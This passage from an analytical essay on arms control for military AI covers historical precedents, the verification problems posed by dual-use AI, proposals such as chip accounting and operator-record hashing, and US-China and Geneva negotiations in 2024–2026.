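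Governments can also misjudge whether a rival would return restraint. If China would hold back as long as the United States did, but Washington is sure it wouldn't, Washington builds military AI, China builds its own in response, and Washington takes this as proof that it was right.

### When the United States went first

On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

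Kennedy took little risk in halting atmospheric tests. American scientists had carried out a large series of them the year before, and he could resume testing if Moscow did. He would also have known, because atmospheric explosions spread radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. Small underground tests are easier to mistake for earthquakes. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell the difference, so they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Both set off more bombs after it than before.

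An earlier pause had failed. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the United States announced a year later that it no longer felt bound. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a long series of tests that it must have been preparing for some time. The 1963 pause lasted because the governments quickly turned it into a treaty they could monitor.

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered these weapons slow and unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972, governments agreed on a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

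The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992.

Supporters of keeping pace can fairly cite this as a case of a rival exploiting American restraint. But the restraint did the United States little harm, because it had other ways to deter an attack and the Soviet Union gained nothing from its program. Former Soviet scientists have also said they assumed the Americans were cheating. Without inspections, Washington could not prove otherwise, so even a Soviet government that preferred mutual restraint might have kept its program.

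In 1995, a third agreement among the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army was developing such a weapon at the time, and a Chinese company was advertising one. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban a few weeks before the conference that adopted it. The ban has no inspections either, yet no army is known to have made deliberate blinding a regular tactic since.

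This ban was easy to keep because it was narrow. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy is harder to give up, because a drone that loses its radio link may have no other way to finish its mission.

Military AI is more like biological weapons than atmospheric nuclear tests, because a government can develop it in secret and under civilian cover. A pause like Kennedy's would have to cover something rivals can observe, such as where armed drone boats sail. The United States has not tried such a pause, so nobody knows whether China or Russia would do the same.

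### What inspections have to achieve

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation immediately. They need to catch violations early enough that cheating doesn't pay.

Suppose the United States and China play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, with the same discount factor of 0.9 as in the bargaining examples. If both hold back forever, each gets 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If China instead cheats secretly for *k* years, after which both countries build, it gets

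40 − 20 × 0.9^*k*.

This comes to 29.4 for six years of secrecy and 30.4 for seven, so cheating is not worthwhile if inspectors can find a secret program within six years. But if being the only country with the weapon were worth 7 a year instead of 4, cheating would be worthwhile with just three years of secrecy.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They write that an agreement on AI can work only if any secret advantage would be small and short-lived. They also assume that the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its adversaries. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage should therefore doubt that any such agreement would hold.

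### Why AI resists arms control

Governments have managed to control some of the many technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is different because its military and civilian versions look almost the same and are also both deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

Inspection would be manageable if military AI were only widespread, or only hard to tell apart from civilian AI. Ships are everywhere, but a destroyer does not look like a ferry, so inspectors can count destroyers without boarding every ship. Nuclear fuel plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but there are few of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's army.

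To tell whether an AI model is used to plan deliveries or air strikes, an inspector would need to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it. That would expose both trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

They expect AI to put other weapons in the dead zone as well. Warships have been easy to recognize partly because they carry crews. A cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant vessel. Militaries might also convert civilian drones for combat in hours instead of months, since much of the work would be retraining software.

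Their argument is strongest for general models and targeting software, and weaker for agreements about what weapons visibly do, such as a rule that drone boats may not fire first.

### A cartel of states and companies

Governments can also make weapons easier to recognize. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Anyone looking at satellite pictures could then tell missiles from space rockets, although neither government had made the change for the sake of arms control.

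Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI powers and companies to create such differences deliberately. They propose a "cartel," a small club whose members would agree on standards for military AI. Members might mark every military system cryptographically, run it on special chips or separate networks, and design it so that people could follow its reasoning. Auditors would check for these features, and outsiders would have to adopt them to get military AI from members. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that refuse safeguards.

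They argue that companies would join out of self-interest. Some buyers pay more for certified wood, so timber companies support certification. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Diamond companies benefit from customs checks that only governments can carry out.

A government that wants to hide a weapon will leave the mark off, so an unmarked system could be either civilian or illegal. Vaynman and Volpe's best answer is that routine openness makes secrecy harder. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. But Iran had to hide buildings and centrifuges, which take up much more room than code.

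Government buying power can also work against limits. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to use it to impose standards, but this year the Pentagon used it to demand that Anthropic drop restrictions. The cartel's rules would differ from Anthropic's restrictions because governments would write them. Still, companies have now seen that a military customer may punish them for being too strict.

They also reject the idea that one country could impose the rules, because they think AI has no choke points like those in the nuclear industry. But the huge American lead in chips suggests that advanced chips are a choke point, at least for the next few years. China might join a club partly to get those chips.

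A successful cartel would let rivals see more clearly what weapons the others had, but it would not limit how many anyone built. Seeing more clearly would help a government that wanted to keep pace without overbuilding. The cartel would also make later limits easier to negotiate.

### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

In Lawfare's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, proposes a way around the problem of secret code. He accepts that inspecting weapons in advance would not work, partly because the owner could change the software after the inspectors left. He would instead have governments prove, after a suspicious attack, that a human had controlled it.

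Under a ban of this kind, remotely controlled weapons would remain legal. Each control station would securely record what the operator saw and did, and the military would send a treaty organization a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the file. The organization could learn nothing about the record's contents from the hash, but an altered file would produce a completely different one. If another country complained about an attack, the organization could ask for the record, recalculate the hash and check whether it matched the one it had received.

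Ukraine already records huge numbers of drone strikes on video, so recording enough of them is feasible. Jammed drones are harder to check, because the recording would show a person marking a truck and then the link failing, but not whether the software then stayed with that truck or picked another. A treaty might have to require drones to break off an attack when they lose their link, which armies under heavy jamming would strongly oppose.

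A record also cannot show that the operator thought about the decision. An officer who approved whatever the software suggested would leave much the same record as one who exercised judgment, although approvals only seconds apart might give him away. And the evidence would arrive only after the attack, during a war in which the accused government might refuse to cooperate. Altmann's method would therefore do more to expose a pattern of violations than to prevent a surprise attack. A government would still need defenses against autonomous weapons in case its enemy cheated.

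### Counting chips

The largest AI models need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, so inspectors have something physical to count. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described one inspection system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model.

A treaty organization would first track advanced chips from the factory to know who owned them. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was training, and the owners would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would check whether the traces on randomly chosen chips matched the records. They could also repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine.

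Inspectors can detect a large secret project by checking a few hundred chips at random. If the project used 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If the project used only 0.1 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Random checks are therefore a good way to find huge training runs, but they would often miss small ones, such as the adaptation of a finished model for military use.

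It also works only for chips on the list. China already has smuggled chips and makes its own, so Beijing would have to let inspectors count both. It wouldn't cover drones at all, because their small processors are too common to track.

No single inspection system could cover all military AI. Accounting for chips could support an agreement to slow the race to superintelligence, including a reciprocal one, but it would reveal little about autonomous weapons. Altmann's records would help inspectors check those weapons but would reveal little about the race to superintelligence.

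### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest and narrowest commitment so far came on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They agreed on no inspections, but neither seemed to want an automated launch system, so neither had much reason to cheat.

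In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

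Neither side can use a channel like this to check what the other is building. It could help after an accident, such as a malfunctioning American drone boat ramming a Chinese patrol ship, but only if the other side answers the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The announcements also do not define what counts as an incident.

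The understanding that followed in November, on military decisions, is much less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," which is a much weaker rule.

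The Chinese account does not confirm either version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and presents this as Xi's own proposal. Xinhua's longer Korean-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Neither report mentions military decisions.

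More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since official accounts leave things out. But Beijing has not publicly committed to it, whereas it did publicly commit to the 2024 nuclear statement, and a government can more easily abandon a promise it has not made in public.

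Bessent's weaker version would also allow most of what worries advocates of restraint. A person could order a major operation and leave every later choice of target to software. Two destroyers could let their drones fire on each other automatically, because a skirmish is not a major operation. The United States could keep the promise easily because it would not have to change its current rules. But from seeing it kept, Beijing would learn little about whether Washington would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

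Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text defining "major" and "involved" would be a real improvement on the interview, even without inspections.

### The conference in Geneva

CCW members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. They agreed only to keep working on a text whose legal status they left open.

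*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks from the perspective of a treaty supporter who followed them closely. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Because the CCW decides by consensus, each objection then weakened the text. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and nonbinding parts. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

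The expert group that has discussed these weapons for years will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist. Governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, and it is some progress, because the group now has to produce a text. But any member can still block the result.

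The United States wanted voluntary standards and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and optional rules.

Russia opposed any negotiations. It blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates had to continue informally, and it kept out observers, including the European Union. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, it also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

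China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it called for a short protocol banning the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A Chinese working paper from 2022 describes unacceptable weapons as lethal, operating without any human intervention, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn to do things their makers did not expect. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any real weapon. Even a jammed drone that chose a new truck to attack by itself would be allowed, because it does not teach itself new functions. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much, and the diplomats did not list it among the countries that resisted binding rules.

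These positions are poor evidence of how rivals would respond to American restraint, because the United States offered none, but they do suggest which game each government thinks it is playing. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a government should at least want to explore a treaty that binds its rivals. Russia's refusal to negotiate looks more like deadlock, in which a government prefers that everyone build the weapons. That would make sense for a country that is using drones in a war and expects autonomy to help. The American refusal is harder to interpret, because Washington may have the same preference or may believe that nobody could enforce a ban. If enforcement is the problem, better verification could change its mind.

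Supporters of a treaty can now try to negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did with land mines in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting 1997 treaty, though most other countries did. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to help stop one.
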